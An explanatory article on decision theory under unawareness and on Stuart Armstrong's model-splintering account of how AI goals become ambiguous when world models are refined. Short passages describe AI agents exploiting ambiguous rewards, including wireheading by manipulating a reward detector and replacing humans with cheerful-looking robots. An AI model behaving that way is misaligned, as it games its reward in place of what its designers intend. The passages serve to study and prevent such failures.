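# Alignment research that draws on decision theory under unawareness

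## How decision theory treats possibilities an agent has not thought of

A person is unaware of a possibility when they have not thought of it. Economists and philosophers distinguish this from uncertainty, in which a person has thought of a possibility but does not know whether it is true. Standard decision theory represents uncertainty by assigning probabilities to a list of possibilities. It assumes the list is complete, so it does not cover a person who has left something off. Research on the problem dates from the late 1980s, when the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern developed a logic for agents with limited awareness. Economists and philosophers have since proposed several rules for how people should change their beliefs and choices when they discover what they had missed.

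Some of the same questions come up in research on artificial intelligence (AI) and long-term risk. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), has studied how a goal becomes ambiguous when an agent replaces the world model used to define it. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which focuses on the worst outcomes advanced technology could bring, have asked how an agent that commits to plans in advance should treat possibilities it discovers later. Anthony DiGiovanni has argued that unawareness prevents people who want to do good impartially, far into the future, from comparing their options.

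### Unawareness and uncertainty

*Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, introduces unawareness with the example of a woman deciding whether to go to her local cinema. She can't find out which film is showing without going there. She expects either a thriller or a comedy but doesn't know which, so she is uncertain about the genre. She is also unaware that the film might be a drama. The possibility hasn't occurred to her, so she has no opinion about it, not even that it is unlikely. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) takes its account of the difference from the economist Burkhard Schipper, who describes uncertainty as a lack of information and unawareness as a lack of conception.

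Unawareness can be trivial or profound. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* counts an agent as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this definition, someone who forgets to consider her health when choosing a career is temporarily unaware of it. The early industrialists were more deeply unaware, because they had no concept of a greenhouse effect that could warm the planet. A conservationist who releases a moth to eat an invasive cactus, without asking whether it will also eat native plants, is somewhere between these two cases.

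Awareness growth occurs when an agent considers a possibility for the first time. The filmgoer's awareness grows when a friend mentions dramas.

### Why conditionalisation fails

Bayesians, who represent degrees of belief as probabilities, have a standard rule for learning, conditionalisation. When a person learns that some statement E is true, her new probability for any statement X should equal her old probability for X given E:

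P_new(X) = P(X and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is above 0.

Suppose the filmgoer gives a thriller probability 0.6 and a comedy 0.4, so P(thriller or comedy) = 1. Her old beliefs assign no probability to a drama, not even zero, so the formula cannot be applied to it. Adding a drama to her old beliefs does not help. A drama is neither a thriller nor a comedy, so its probability would have to be 0. Whatever E she learns afterwards, P(drama and E) cannot exceed P(drama), so the fraction stays at 0. She also cannot conditionalise on the film's being a drama, because she would have to divide by zero.

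The philosopher Mahtani (2020) argues in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that if the drama first enters with probability zero, conditionalisation cannot raise that probability later, for the reason just given. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) describe Bayesian learning in general as a shrinking of the universe, in which news removes possibilities and never adds any.

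### Expansion, refinement and the catch-all

Theorists call the two ways awareness can grow expansion and refinement. Expansion happens when the filmgoer thinks of dramas, a possibility outside the ones she already had. Refinement happens when she realises that the film's language could be easy or hard to follow, and so splits each possibility she already had into finer ones.

Steele and Stefánsson distinguish expansion from refinement precisely by describing each possibility as a list of the simple statements that are true in it. If the film may be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy, the filmgoer has four possibilities with two statements each. Thinking of dramas gives her six, still with two statements each ("French, drama"). Thinking of difficulty instead gives her eight, with three statements each ("French, thriller, easy"). Expansion adds possibilities without lengthening any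 of the lists, while refinement also lengthens at least some of them, and a single discovery can involve both.

Some theorists would include a catch-all from the beginning, a single hypothesis that stands for everything the agent has not thought of. A filmgoer with a catch-all might start by assigning probability 0.48 to a thriller, 0.32 to a comedy and 0.2 to something else. When she thinks of dramas, she takes their probability out of the 0.2. The expansion is then a refinement of the catch-all, so the problem with zero disappears. But she has to assign a probability to a hypothesis whose content she cannot state. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon thought nobody could do this reliably, and many later writers have agreed with him.

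### Reverse Bayesianism

Karni and Vierø's paper, which a journal published in 2013, contains the best-known rule for agents without a catch-all. They named it reverse Bayesianism. Under this rule, the probability ratios between possibilities already considered stay the same when awareness grows. If P stands for the old probabilities and P+ for the new ones, then for any two old possibilities A and B that had probabilities above zero:

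P+(A) / P+(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Suppose the filmgoer thinks of dramas and gives them a probability of 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the two genres she already had in mind. She has to keep their old proportion, so she multiplies each old probability by 0.8.

| Genre | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Comedy | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Drama | not considered | 0.2 |
| Thriller divided by comedy | 1.5 | 1.5 |

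The name makes sense if one runs the calculation backwards. If she later learns that the film is not a drama, ordinary conditionalisation returns her probabilities from 0.48 and 0.32 to their original values, 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and 0.32/0.8 = 0.4.

The rule is stricter for a refinement, in which she only divides thrillers and comedies into easy and hard films. She adds no third genre, so the two probabilities must still sum to 1, and keeping their old ratio fixes thrillers at exactly 0.6 and comedies at 0.4. The rule leaves open only how she splits each genre's probability between easy and hard films.

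Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. In their framework, possibilities are called states, and each state specifies the consequence of every available act. Two acts and two consequences therefore give four states. Discovering a third consequence is an expansion, because it adds five new states to the original four. Discovering a third act is a refinement, because it splits each of the original four states in two. The agent maximises expected utility at every level of awareness, and further axioms connect her choices at one level to her choices at the next. Other economists use a separate space of states for each level of awareness and link the spaces by projections.

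Under the main axiom for an expansion, an agent's preference between two bets must stay the same after the discovery if both bets yield the same utility in each new state. For example, the filmgoer is indifferent between a bet that yields 2 units of utility if the film is a thriller and one that yields 3 units if it is a comedy, because both have an expected value of 1.2 at the old probabilities. She then thinks of dramas, and both bets yield nothing on a drama. Her indifference has to persist, so 2 × P+(thriller) must equal 3 × P+(comedy), and the ratio of P+(thriller) to P+(comedy) is 1.5, as before.

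This argument works only if the prizes are worth as much to her after the discovery as before it. If thinking of dramas changed how she valued the prizes, her choices between the bets could stay the same while her probabilities moved, or the reverse. Karni and Vierø therefore add an axiom called invariant risk preferences. It concerns lotteries, which are gambles with stated chances, such as an even chance of 100 pounds or nothing. Under the axiom, the agent ranks all lotteries over the consequences she already knew in the same order before and after her awareness grows. If she preferred 40 pounds for certain to that gamble, she still does after thinking of a new possibility. Her new utility function then extends the old one without changing the old values. Chakravarty and colleagues report that the economists Adam Dominiak and Gerelt Tserenjigmid later showed that this axiom need not be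 assumed separately, because it follows from the expected-utility axioms together with the ones that link choices across levels of awareness. Whether it is assumed or derived, it is a substantial commitment, because it means that discoveries can add to what the agent cares about but never change how she values what she already knew.

### What the rule leaves open

Reverse Bayesianism does not determine the 0.2. The filmgoer could have given dramas 0.01 or 0.9 and still obeyed the rule, provided that thrillers stayed one and a half times as probable as comedies. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this but deny that it is a special weakness. They point out that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine an agent's prior probabilities, just as their theory does not determine the probability of a newly discovered event. In both cases the number comes from the agent's own preferences. This seems a fair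 comparison between two formal theories, but it is of little use to somebody who wants to know how much room to leave for surprises before they happen. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin have proposed to settle that question by induction from past experience.

Chakravarty and colleagues looked for an extra assumption that would determine the new probabilities. For example, a patient is comparing two drugs. She is sure that drug A never causes a rash, and she assigns probability 0.4 to a rash from drug B. Then she learns that drug A can cause a rash, with probability 0.2. Reverse Bayesianism reduces the probabilities of her old states to 0.48 (no rash from either drug) and 0.32 (a rash from B alone). It does not determine how the remaining 0.2 is divided between a rash from A alone and a rash from both. Chakravarty and colleagues assume that the acts behave like independent trials,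 which they call act independence. The 0.2 then divides in the same six-to-four ratio as the old states, giving 0.12 for a rash from A alone and 0.08 for a rash from both.

The assumption of act independence is often false. Someone prone to allergies may react to both drugs, just as, in one of the paper's examples, the risks of catching HIV by different routes all depend on how common the virus is. Even if act independence holds, the patient has to learn the total of 0.2 from outside the theory.

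### Discoveries that bear on the old comparison

The rule is attractive because many discoveries seem irrelevant to the agent's earlier comparisons. A filmgoer who realizes that the film might be a drama learns nothing about whether a thriller is more likely than a comedy. Critics have looked for discoveries that are relevant to the earlier comparison.

Steele and Stefánsson give a counterexample set in the same cinema. The filmgoer realises that the film's language may be easy or hard. It then occurs to her that the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would probably pick a film with easy language, which she associates with thrillers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives probability 0.8 to an easy film, and that a thriller has probability 0.8 if the film is easy and 0.4 if it is hard. Her probability for a thriller rises from 0.6 to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, and the ratio of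 her probability for a thriller to that for a comedy rises from 1.5 to about 2.6. She has broken the rule in a pure refinement, where it should hold most firmly, yet she does not seem irrational. For expansion, they use an example from physics. When physicists came to know Einstein's special theory of relativity, their relative confidence changed in hypotheses about the speed of light that they had already been comparing.

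A defender of the rule can say that the filmgoer is only correcting sloppy thinking, because she knew all along what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she could not have drawn the inference earlier, because she lacked the idea that connects the owner's character with the genre. Another defence divides the episode into two stages, pure awareness growth, which preserves the ratio, and then ordinary learning, which changes it. But no evidence arrives in the second stage, so the defender has to assume that she changes her mind without anything prompting her to. Some defenders hold that "the film is a thriller" means something different after the discovery, so the filmgoer no longer has any old possibility to compare. This saves the rule, but the rule then applies to almost nothing. The two-stage defence is arguably the best of the three because it keeps the formula intact,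 though its second stage remains unexplained.

Mahtani's objection uses two cases. In one, a guest is staying in a flat with Bob, who is a tenant, and Bob's landlord. She hears singing from the shower and assigns probability 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Bob is the only tenant she has thought of, so she also assigns 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. She then realizes that another tenant may live there. If all the ratios between her old probabilities must stay the same, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally probable, so the other tenant gets zero. The natural repair is to keep the ratio between the landlord and Bob fixed and let the probability of "a tenant" grow.

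In the other case, she is about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed, and she believes that the tails side always shows a lion. She gives 0.5 to heads, 0.5 to tails and 0.5 to the lion. Then she finds out that some ten-pence coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. The repair that worked in the flat would keep the ratio between heads and the lion fixed. Any probability she gave to Stonehenge would then come partly from heads, so she would believe that a fair coin lands heads less than half the time.

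| | Singer in the shower | Toss of the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Before | landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | heads 0.5, lion 0.5 |
| A sensible result | landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 | heads 0.5, lion 0.4, Stonehenge 0.1 |
| Ratio that holds | landlord to Bob | heads to tails |
| Ratio that changes | landlord to any tenant | heads to lion |

The two cases have the same initial probabilities and the same logical structure but call for opposite treatment, so no restriction on the rule based only on those features can get both right. Mahtani concludes that something else in the guest's mind must make the difference, and proposes that people have dispositional attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. A guest on a first visit to what looks like shared lodgings would be mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while an old friend of the household would be astonished,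 even if neither had thought of another tenant before. On the usual account, neither had any attitude that could explain this difference. Mahtani only sketches how such attitudes would determine the new probabilities, but if she is right, much of what economists describe as unawareness is closer to belief that has not yet come to mind.

These objections do not refute Karni and Vierø's theorem, which follows from its axioms. Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may be defensible in the restricted settings its proponents had in mind, but it is hard to know when a real discovery belongs to such a setting. In the flat example, the rule gives a sensible answer if one takes the landlord and Bob as the basic states. In the coin example, it does so only if one takes heads and tails as basic and treats the lion as a detail. Someone must choose the right description before applying the rule, and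 that choice largely determines the answer.

### Whether any special rule is needed

Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, draws a more sweeping conclusion. He adds a counterexample of his own, in which someone doesn't know the politics of their friend Jan and gives probability one third each to Jan's being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. They then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. Still knowing nothing about how common any of these views are, they give a quarter to each of the four. The probability that Jan is a liberal has risen from a third to a half, while the probability that Jan is a conservative has fallen to a quarter. One may object that these beliefs depend on how finely the list is divided, and that the two kinds of liberal are subcategories that should share the liberals' third. Pettigrew answers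 that political labels have no fixed hierarchy of this sort. The reply is weaker where such a hierarchy exists, as with the two sides of a coin.

In his main argument, Pettigrew asks what each of the existing arguments for conditionalisation supports when an agent's awareness grows but she gets no new evidence. One of them, due to Peter M. Brown, shows that an agent who plans to conditionalise can expect to make the best choices, judged by her present beliefs. The argument requires her to know what she would believe in each possible world. But the possibilities she is now aware of do not specify how her awareness will grow, and she cannot list the ways it might grow without becoming aware of them. The expected value of a plan is therefore undefined, so the argument supports no constraint, a result Pettigrew labels "Anything Goes".

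Another argument starts from the requirement that the agent avoid sets of bets that would lose her money whatever happens. It concludes that her present probabilities must be a weighted average of those she might come to have, a condition called the Weak Reflection Principle. Suppose she gives probability 1/2 each to Jan being on the political left and on the right. She may plan to lower the left to 5/12 if she thinks of a distinction among left-wing views, and to raise it to 7/12 if she thinks of one among right-wing views. This plan is odd, but it satisfies the principle because the two results average to 1/2. Almost any response satisfies it if she pairs it with an opposite one. At the other extreme, some arguments lead to Conservatism, which requires her to keep her old probability for everything she had already considered. If those probabilities summed to 1, any new possibility added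 to the list would have to get probability zero. Pettigrew takes the disagreement among these results as a sign that rationality constrains responses to awareness growth far less than responses to evidence.

de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, thinks the search for a new theory was a mistake, because orthodox Bayesianism can already describe awareness growth. On her account the full space of possibilities never changes. What grows is the agent's capacity to tell possibilities apart, so every case is a refinement, and a case that looks like an expansion is a refinement of a catch-all. She therefore has to defend the catch-all against the charge that nobody can rationally assign it a probability.

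She replies that one can know useful things about a hypothesis without knowing its content. Someone who receives a wrapped book from a lover of experimental literature may have good reason to think it is neither a novel nor a volume of poems, even if they can't think of any other kind of book. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may reasonably expect that nobody has yet formulated the true one. Ordinary hypotheses can also be just as hard to assess. A layperson told of two rival theories in fundamental physics is no better able to assess either of them than to assess "something else".

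De Canson's examples show that a catch-all can sometimes have a reasonable probability. They do not supply one in harder cases, where the agent has no record of similar surprises and does not know who wrapped the book. Her view also changes how we should interpret the filmgoer's initial probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. These add up to 1, which for an orthodox Bayesian means she was certain that the film would be a thriller or a comedy. If she had merely not thought of anything else, she should have had a catch-all from the start.

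### Experiments on reverse Bayesianism

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that test whether people follow the rule, which is a separate question from whether they should. Conference slides of the same title (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2023) give the detailed results.

In one experiment, 344 students in Germany watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 balls worth 190, then stated how probable each prize was under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers. The experimenters then revealed a hidden urn with 15 balls of a new value, either 15 tokens or 375, and emptied it into the original one. The students stated their probabilities again. To surprise students without deceiving them, the experimenters used two conditions. In one, they told students that the original urn held only two prizes, and the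 new balls did not affect the payment already at stake. In the other, they warned students that new balls might be added, and the new balls counted toward payment immediately.

The students' answers before the surprise directly show unawareness. Their stated probabilities did not have to sum to 1, so they could leave some probability for prizes they had not yet seen. Of the 344 students, 327 left none, including 182 of the 193 who had received the warning. After the surprise, students lowered their estimates for both old prizes by between 0.08 and 0.14 on average, and the ratio between the two barely changed. The change in the ratio was significant in only one of the four groups, which had received the warning and then saw the high prize. In that group, 61 of 100 students shifted the ratio in one direction and 29 in the other (corrected p = 0.004), although the average shift was close to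 zero.

In the other experiment, 174 students in Britain drew marbles from virtual urns with two, three or four colours. After each draw, they gave a probability for each colour seen so far and one for any other colour. The ratios again showed no significant change after correction for the number of tests. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many students did not change their estimates at all. In one task, the ratio stayed constant in 126 of 252 comparisons, but in 93 of those the student had not changed any estimate for a colour already seen.

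An urn is also the most favorable setting for the rule. The old balls stay in the urn when new ones arrive, so the discovery cannot bear on the old comparison, and Becker and colleagues themselves note that rationality requires a constant ratio in such a case. Their later journal article, *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2024), covers a harder situation, in which the whole regime may have changed. It reports that people then eventually abandon their old model for a completely different one. People thus seem to keep old ratios when a discovery adds to the old situation without changing it, which is roughly when the philosophers' objections would allow them to.

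### Ontological crises, cluelessness and imprecise probabilities

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces the model of the world that its goal refers to. For example, a machine might have the goal of keeping a room's level of phlogiston constant. Early chemists thought burning things gave off this substance. If the machine adopts modern chemistry, nothing in its new model corresponds to phlogiston. Karni and Vierø's agents never face this problem, because every consequence they cared about before a discovery remains in their model afterwards, with its value unchanged.

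Cluelessness means having no justified view about which of two actions has better consequences overall. A person who gives money to one charity instead of another also changes, in small ways, who meets whom and which children are born. Over centuries these side effects may outweigh the good she intended, and she may have no reasonable estimate of whether they will be good or bad overall. She is in a worse position than someone predicting the toss of a fair coin, who can at least treat both sides as equally likely. Unawareness makes the problem worse because some of the side effects may be of a kind that nobody has thought of.

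Imprecise probabilities represent beliefs by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. A filmgoer who cannot say how much probability to leave for unlisted genres might use every distribution that gives the catch-all a probability between 0.05 and 0.4. One option may then have a higher expected value than another on some of these distributions and a lower one on others, and under many decision rules for such sets, neither option counts as better. Philosophers usually use this approach when the evidence does not justify an exact probability, and de Canson suggests that it may suit some catch-alls for the same reason. The economist Asen Kochov, whose work Karni and Vierø summarise, arrived at such a set differently, by modelling a decision-maker who knows that her picture of the world may be incomplete.

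## Model splintering: how a goal becomes ambiguous when a model is refined

Karni and Vierø's agents can discover new consequences without changing how they value the old ones. This works only if the concepts they value stay well defined after the discovery, and some do not. People in an honour culture would probably have described honour as a single, definite thing. To a modern reader it looks like a combination of reputation, reciprocity, chastity, vengeance and personal integrity, which often do not occur together. If Homer had programmed a machine to increase people's honour, it would be hard to say today which of these the machine should pursue.

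In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a formal account of this problem, which he called model splintering. A goal splinters when an agent replaces the model that gave the goal its meaning with one that allows several conflicting versions of the goal. In a 2022 interview on episode 18 of AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment, Armstrong described a continuum with ontological crises, such as learning that phlogiston does not exist, at one end and the question of whether a repainted car is still a car at the other.

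Political loyalties can splinter too. In *“Generalised” models*, Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian in the 1980s who was both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. Such a person rarely had to choose between these loyalties until Yugoslavia broke up. Their earlier preferences, however strong, did not determine which one to choose.

### Features, environments and probabilities

Armstrong represents a model by three components, M = {F, E, Q}:

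- F is the set of features, the properties the model can describe, such as pressure or colour.
- E is the set of environments, the situations in which the model is valid.
- Q is a probability distribution, which allows someone who knows some features of an environment to predict others.

In Newtonian mechanics, for example, F includes mass, velocity and time. E contains only situations where relativity and quantum effects make little difference. Predictions have the form Q(E1 | E2), the probability that the environment belongs to the set E1 given that it belongs to E2. Any ordinary Bayesian model fits this scheme, with its possible worlds as the environments and its prior as Q.

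*Model splintering formalism*, a technical companion to the proposal, gives the formal definitions. A feature consists of a label and a set of possible values. It may take several values at once, as frequency does for white light, or none, as height does. A world is any combination of values for all the features, and E, the model's set of environments, is a subset of the worlds. For example, two yes-or-no features of an object, red and smooth, give four possible worlds, and a model that covers only smooth red objects and rough blue ones has two of these as its environments.

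The labels have no meaning of their own. Temperature and the frequency of light both take positive numbers, so their sets of values are identical. Much of the meaning comes from Q. If a quantity is related in the right way to pressure, volume and amount of gas, it serves as temperature whatever its label.

Q may also be incomplete. The ideal gas law gives a gas's temperature from its pressure, volume and amount, but it does not give the pressure from the volume alone. A full Bayesian model would use a prior over pressures to fill this gap. Many scientific models contain no such prior, so Armstrong allows Q to leave some questions open.

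### How one model improves on another

A model refinement replaces M with a new model M* = {F*, E*, Q*} that covers at least the same situations and does better by some criterion, such as accuracy or simplicity. A map q takes environments in E*₀, a subset of E* that may be all of it, to environments in E. Every environment in E must have at least one new environment mapped to it, and may have several.

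The map makes it possible to compare the two models on the old model's territory. Write q⁻¹(E1) for all the new environments that q takes into E1. The new model's predictions, translated into the old model's terms, are then

Q*₀(E1 | E2) = Q*(q⁻¹(E1) | q⁻¹(E2)).

M* is a model refinement of M if Q*₀ is at least as good as Q. The companion piece describes "at least as good" as some mix of accuracy and simplicity but does not specify the mix.

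In Armstrong's main example, the old model is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T of a gas through a constant R. The law treats all gases alike and works well under ordinary conditions, so E contains only those conditions. The van der Waals equation is more accurate, partly because it accounts for the space that the molecules themselves occupy, which differs from gas to gas. Armstrong's new model therefore has one extra feature, the volume of a mole of the molecules, which the map q drops. A litre of nitrogen and a litre of carbon dioxide at the same temperature and pressure are two environments in the new model, but q maps both to the same old environment, a litre of gas.

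Suppose a 24.6-litre container holds one mole of gas at 300 kelvin. The ideal gas law predicts a pressure of 1.001 atmospheres. With textbook constants, the van der Waals equation gives 1.000 for nitrogen and 0.997 for carbon dioxide. If half of all such containers hold nitrogen and half hold carbon dioxide, Q*₀ is an even mixture of these two predictions, which is slightly more accurate than the ideal gas law's single prediction. The differences are larger in a one-litre container, which belongs to E* but not to E. There the ideal gas law predicts 24.6 atmospheres, while the van der Waals equation gives about 24.3 for nitrogen and 22.1 for carbon dioxide.

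*Model splintering formalism* also lists other kinds of model refinement.

| Change to the model | Example |
|---|---|
| Better probabilities only | Predicting how light bends from the sine of its angle instead of the angle itself |
| More environments, same features | Extending Newtonian mechanics from the Earth to the solar system |
| New features that interact with the old ones | Adding electromagnetism to Newtonian mechanics |
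| New features that leave the old predictions alone | Letting the planets in a model of their orbits rotate slowly |

Model refinement is a broader term than refinement in the theory of unawareness, because it includes improving the probabilities and adding environments, neither of which splits an existing environment. Adding environments looks more like what that theory calls expansion.

### Rubes and bleggs

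A reward function R assigns a number to each environment, and an agent tries to make that number as high as possible. When the agent adopts a new model, it needs a new reward function R* that assigns numbers to the new environments. Armstrong calls R* a refactoring of R if, for every environment e* in E*₀,

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)).

The new reward must therefore equal the old one wherever the old model applied. The equation does not constrain R* in environments outside E*₀, because they have no counterpart in the old model, so two refactorings can assign the same rewards within E*₀ and different rewards everywhere else.

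The simplest example uses two kinds of object that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky invented. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and don't glow in the dark. Bleggs are furred blue eggs that contain vanadium and do glow in the dark. The old model has two features, red and smooth, and predicts that an object is red exactly when it is smooth. The old reward is the number of red objects, so a room with 10 rubes and 10 bleggs has a reward of 10.

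The new model adds two features, cube and dark, and predicts that all four features go together. Counting red objects is still a refactoring of the old reward, but so is counting smooth objects, counting cubes or counting dark objects, because each count is 10. So is any weighted sum of the four counts whose weights add up to 1. One of Armstrong's examples adds the number of cubes, half the number of smooth objects and half the number of dark ones, then subtracts the number of red ones. This comes to 10 + 5 + 5 − 10 = 10, although it penalises the property that the old reward counted.

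The new model can describe a blue cube but gives it probability zero, so all these rewards are equal in every environment that might occur, and the choice among them does not yet matter. It starts to matter if someone brings in a furred object that is otherwise like a rube (a dark red cube).

| Reward | 10 rubes and 10 bleggs | After adding a dark red furred cube |
|---|---|---|
| Red objects | 10 | 11 |
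| Smooth objects | 10 | 10 |
| Cubes | 10 | 11 |
| Dark objects | 10 | 11 |
| Cubes + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red | 10 | 10.5 |

The reward has now splintered. If furred cubes are easier to make than smooth ones, an agent that counts red objects will fill the room with furred cubes, while an agent that counts smooth objects will make no furred cubes. Nothing in the original room shows which agent has interpreted its task correctly.

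Adding finer features to a model does not by itself make the reward ambiguous. Suppose the new model distinguishes four colours, and 7 of the 10 rubes turn out to be red and 3 reddish purple, while all the bleggs are blue or bluish purple. Counting red and reddish-purple objects together gives 10, as does counting smooth ones. Counting only the pure red ones gives 7, so that count is not a refactoring. The reward remains clear as long as the new distinctions line up with the old ones. It becomes ambiguous in an environment where features that used to occur together no longer do.

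### Grue and the need for simplicity

Without further restriction, however, every reward would splinter almost all the time under this definition. Suppose the added object is an ordinary rube, identical to the other ten. One refactoring counts all red objects and gives 11, while another leaves out the new rube and gives 10. Both match the old reward perfectly on the original room. The same problem arises if the only change is that a few more seconds pass, because a reward can also treat objects differently after a certain time.

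The philosopher Nelson Goodman used a similar construction to raise a problem about induction. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and finds it green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined before the date supports "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", but the two statements imply different colors for emeralds first examined later.

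To exclude such cases, Armstrong counts only natural refactorings, which approximately match the old reward on E*₀ and have a simple definition in terms of new features that are themselves simple. A model refinement splinters R if R has no unique natural refactoring in the new model, either because two or more candidates conflict or because there are none. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong said that the ancient Greek concepts of air and fire as elements have no real extrapolation in modern physics, although some of the predictions people made with them still hold, such as that a rock thrown into a pond will fall. Temperature, by contrast, extrapolates to both a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold.

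Armstrong acknowledges that this definition depends on two terms he leaves open. "Simply" might mean that a short computer program can calculate the reward, but the length of a program depends on which features the programmer can use. For instance, a new feature could be the temperature or the distance from a standard temperature. "Keep the room warm" is simple to write using the temperature, but "keep the room at the standard temperature" is just as simple using the distance, and may fit the same past data. Goodman's puzzle has the same structure, because someone who grew up with "grue" would find "green" the complicated word.

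"Approximately equal" requires a tolerance, and Armstrong would prefer to measure the degree of splintering rather than give a yes-or-no answer. In one of his examples, a typical environment contains a billion rubes and a single furred one, so counting red objects and counting smooth ones give results that differ by only one part in a billion. But an agent that benefits from the difference can make more furred rubes. A tolerance based on the environments an agent has seen could therefore fail in the environments it will create.

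Excluding complicated rewards can also rule out what the manager wants. For example, a factory might keep one rube in a display case for visitors, and a sorting machine should leave it there. The reward that matches the manager's wishes then contains an exception for one particular object, much like the reward that excluded the added rube.

In an interview for AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Armstrong about grue-like rewards, using the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that grows longer nearly every day. Someone who wants a high bank balance has only wanted it while the blockchain was shorter than it will be tomorrow. One extrapolation keeps the wish, and another reverses it when the blockchain reaches a certain length. Filan asked whether this meant splintering was always happening. Armstrong agreed that it was, but said that the set of acceptable extrapolations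 does not grow along with the set of possible ones.

Armstrong argued for ignoring the reversal because it makes the reward more complicated, no other human value behaves that way, and people would reject it if asked. He also suggested that arbitrary reversals might cancel out against equally arbitrary changes in the other direction. Filan replied that averaging a wish with its exact opposite gives zero, so the agent would stop caring about anything. Armstrong's fallback was that the problem is exactly analogous to induction about facts, and he named complexity and people's preferences about their own preferences as sources for a prior over concepts. This is a reasonable answer, since scientists manage without a solution to Goodman's puzzle, but it means that {F, E, Q} only locates the ambiguity and the prior has to resolve it.

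### Why small steps can hide an ambiguity

Ordinary refactoring is transitive. If a reward carries over exactly from one model to a second, and from the second to a third, it carries over exactly from the first to the third. Natural refactoring is not transitive, because there may be one obvious way to carry the reward over at each step but several ways to carry it from the first model to the third.

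Suppose a human trains an agent on 10 red cubes and 10 blue eggs and rewards it for red objects. The agent's model has only one feature, colour. The agent then moves to a larger world that also contains 5 red eggs and 2 blue cubes. While colour is the only feature, the natural way to extend the reward is to count red objects, which gives 15. If the agent later learns to recognise shapes, it will keep counting red objects and find no ambiguity.

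Now suppose the agent compares the training set directly with the final model, which has both colour and shape. Every rewarded object in the training set was both red and a cube, so the human might have been counting either red objects or cubes. The larger world has 15 red objects and 12 cubes. The agent missed this ambiguity when it took the two steps separately, because it settled on colour before it knew about shape.

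Armstrong concludes that an agent should check for splintering against a model of its training environment, not against the latest version of its reward. The agent must therefore keep the original data and reinterpret them whenever it finds a new feature. This also helps with features that neither the agent nor its trainer noticed at first. If every rube in the training set happened to contain palladium and many rubes elsewhere contain vanadium, an agent that learns about the metals can return to its examples and see that they do not determine which rubes count.

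The same check could reveal wireheading, in which an agent manipulates its own reward signal instead of doing its task. During training, "the object is red" and "my detector registers red" are always true together. When a model includes both features and environments where they differ, the reward splinters, because it could depend on either the object's real color or the detector's reading.

### Feature-preserving rewards

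A training set may also omit a feature because the feature never varies. Suppose someone trains an AI to distinguish happy humans from sad ones. All the examples are human, so nothing in the training reward favours humans over robots, and the AI might replace people with cheerful-looking machines. Armstrong proposes making the agent prefer environments that resemble those in its training data.

The resemblance term is R_M(e) = log Q(e), the logarithm of the probability that the old model assigns to the environment e. It is close to zero for common environments and very negative for rare ones. Armstrong suggests giving it a lower limit so that it does not fall to minus infinity. He offers two ways to combine it with the training reward R_τ. They are the product (max R_τ − R_τ) × R_M, where max R_τ is the highest training reward, and the sum R_τ + α × R_M, where the constant α sets the strength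 of the penalty.

The two behave quite differently. The table below uses invented probabilities, natural logarithms and α = 0.1, for a case where the robots look happy enough to earn the full training reward.

| Environment | Training reward | Q | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy humans | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Cheerful-looking robots | 1 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Sad humans | 0 | 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.23 |

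The product does not solve the problem it was meant for, because its penalty disappears whenever the training reward is at its maximum, so it ranks the robots equal to the happy humans. The sum ranks the humans first, but only if α is large enough. If the robots could earn a training reward of 2, their total would be 1.31 and they would rank first again.

Armstrong expects feature-preserving rewards to be too restrictive to use unmodified. If time is one of the features, every moment after training is unlike the training data. If all the people in the training set share a characteristic, the reward penalises people without it. One remedy is to include robots in the training set as negative examples. Another is to let the programmers specify which features may change, such as by allowing time to advance, or by telling a medical AI that healthy brain activity matters even when it no longer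 accompanies healthy digestion. Both remedies help only with features that someone has already thought of.

### Detecting when a reward has splintered

A sequel, *Reward splintering for AI design*, applies the idea to a machine that serves customers and receives a reward when they click a button marked "I'm happy with that interaction". The machine adds features to its model as it learns more. It may learn that customers who arrive in a good mood click more often, which improves its predictions without raising doubt about what the reward depends on. It may then learn that nearly everyone who clicks the button also smiles. The reward might now depend on clicks or on smiles, but pursuing either one produces the other, so the choice does not yet matter.

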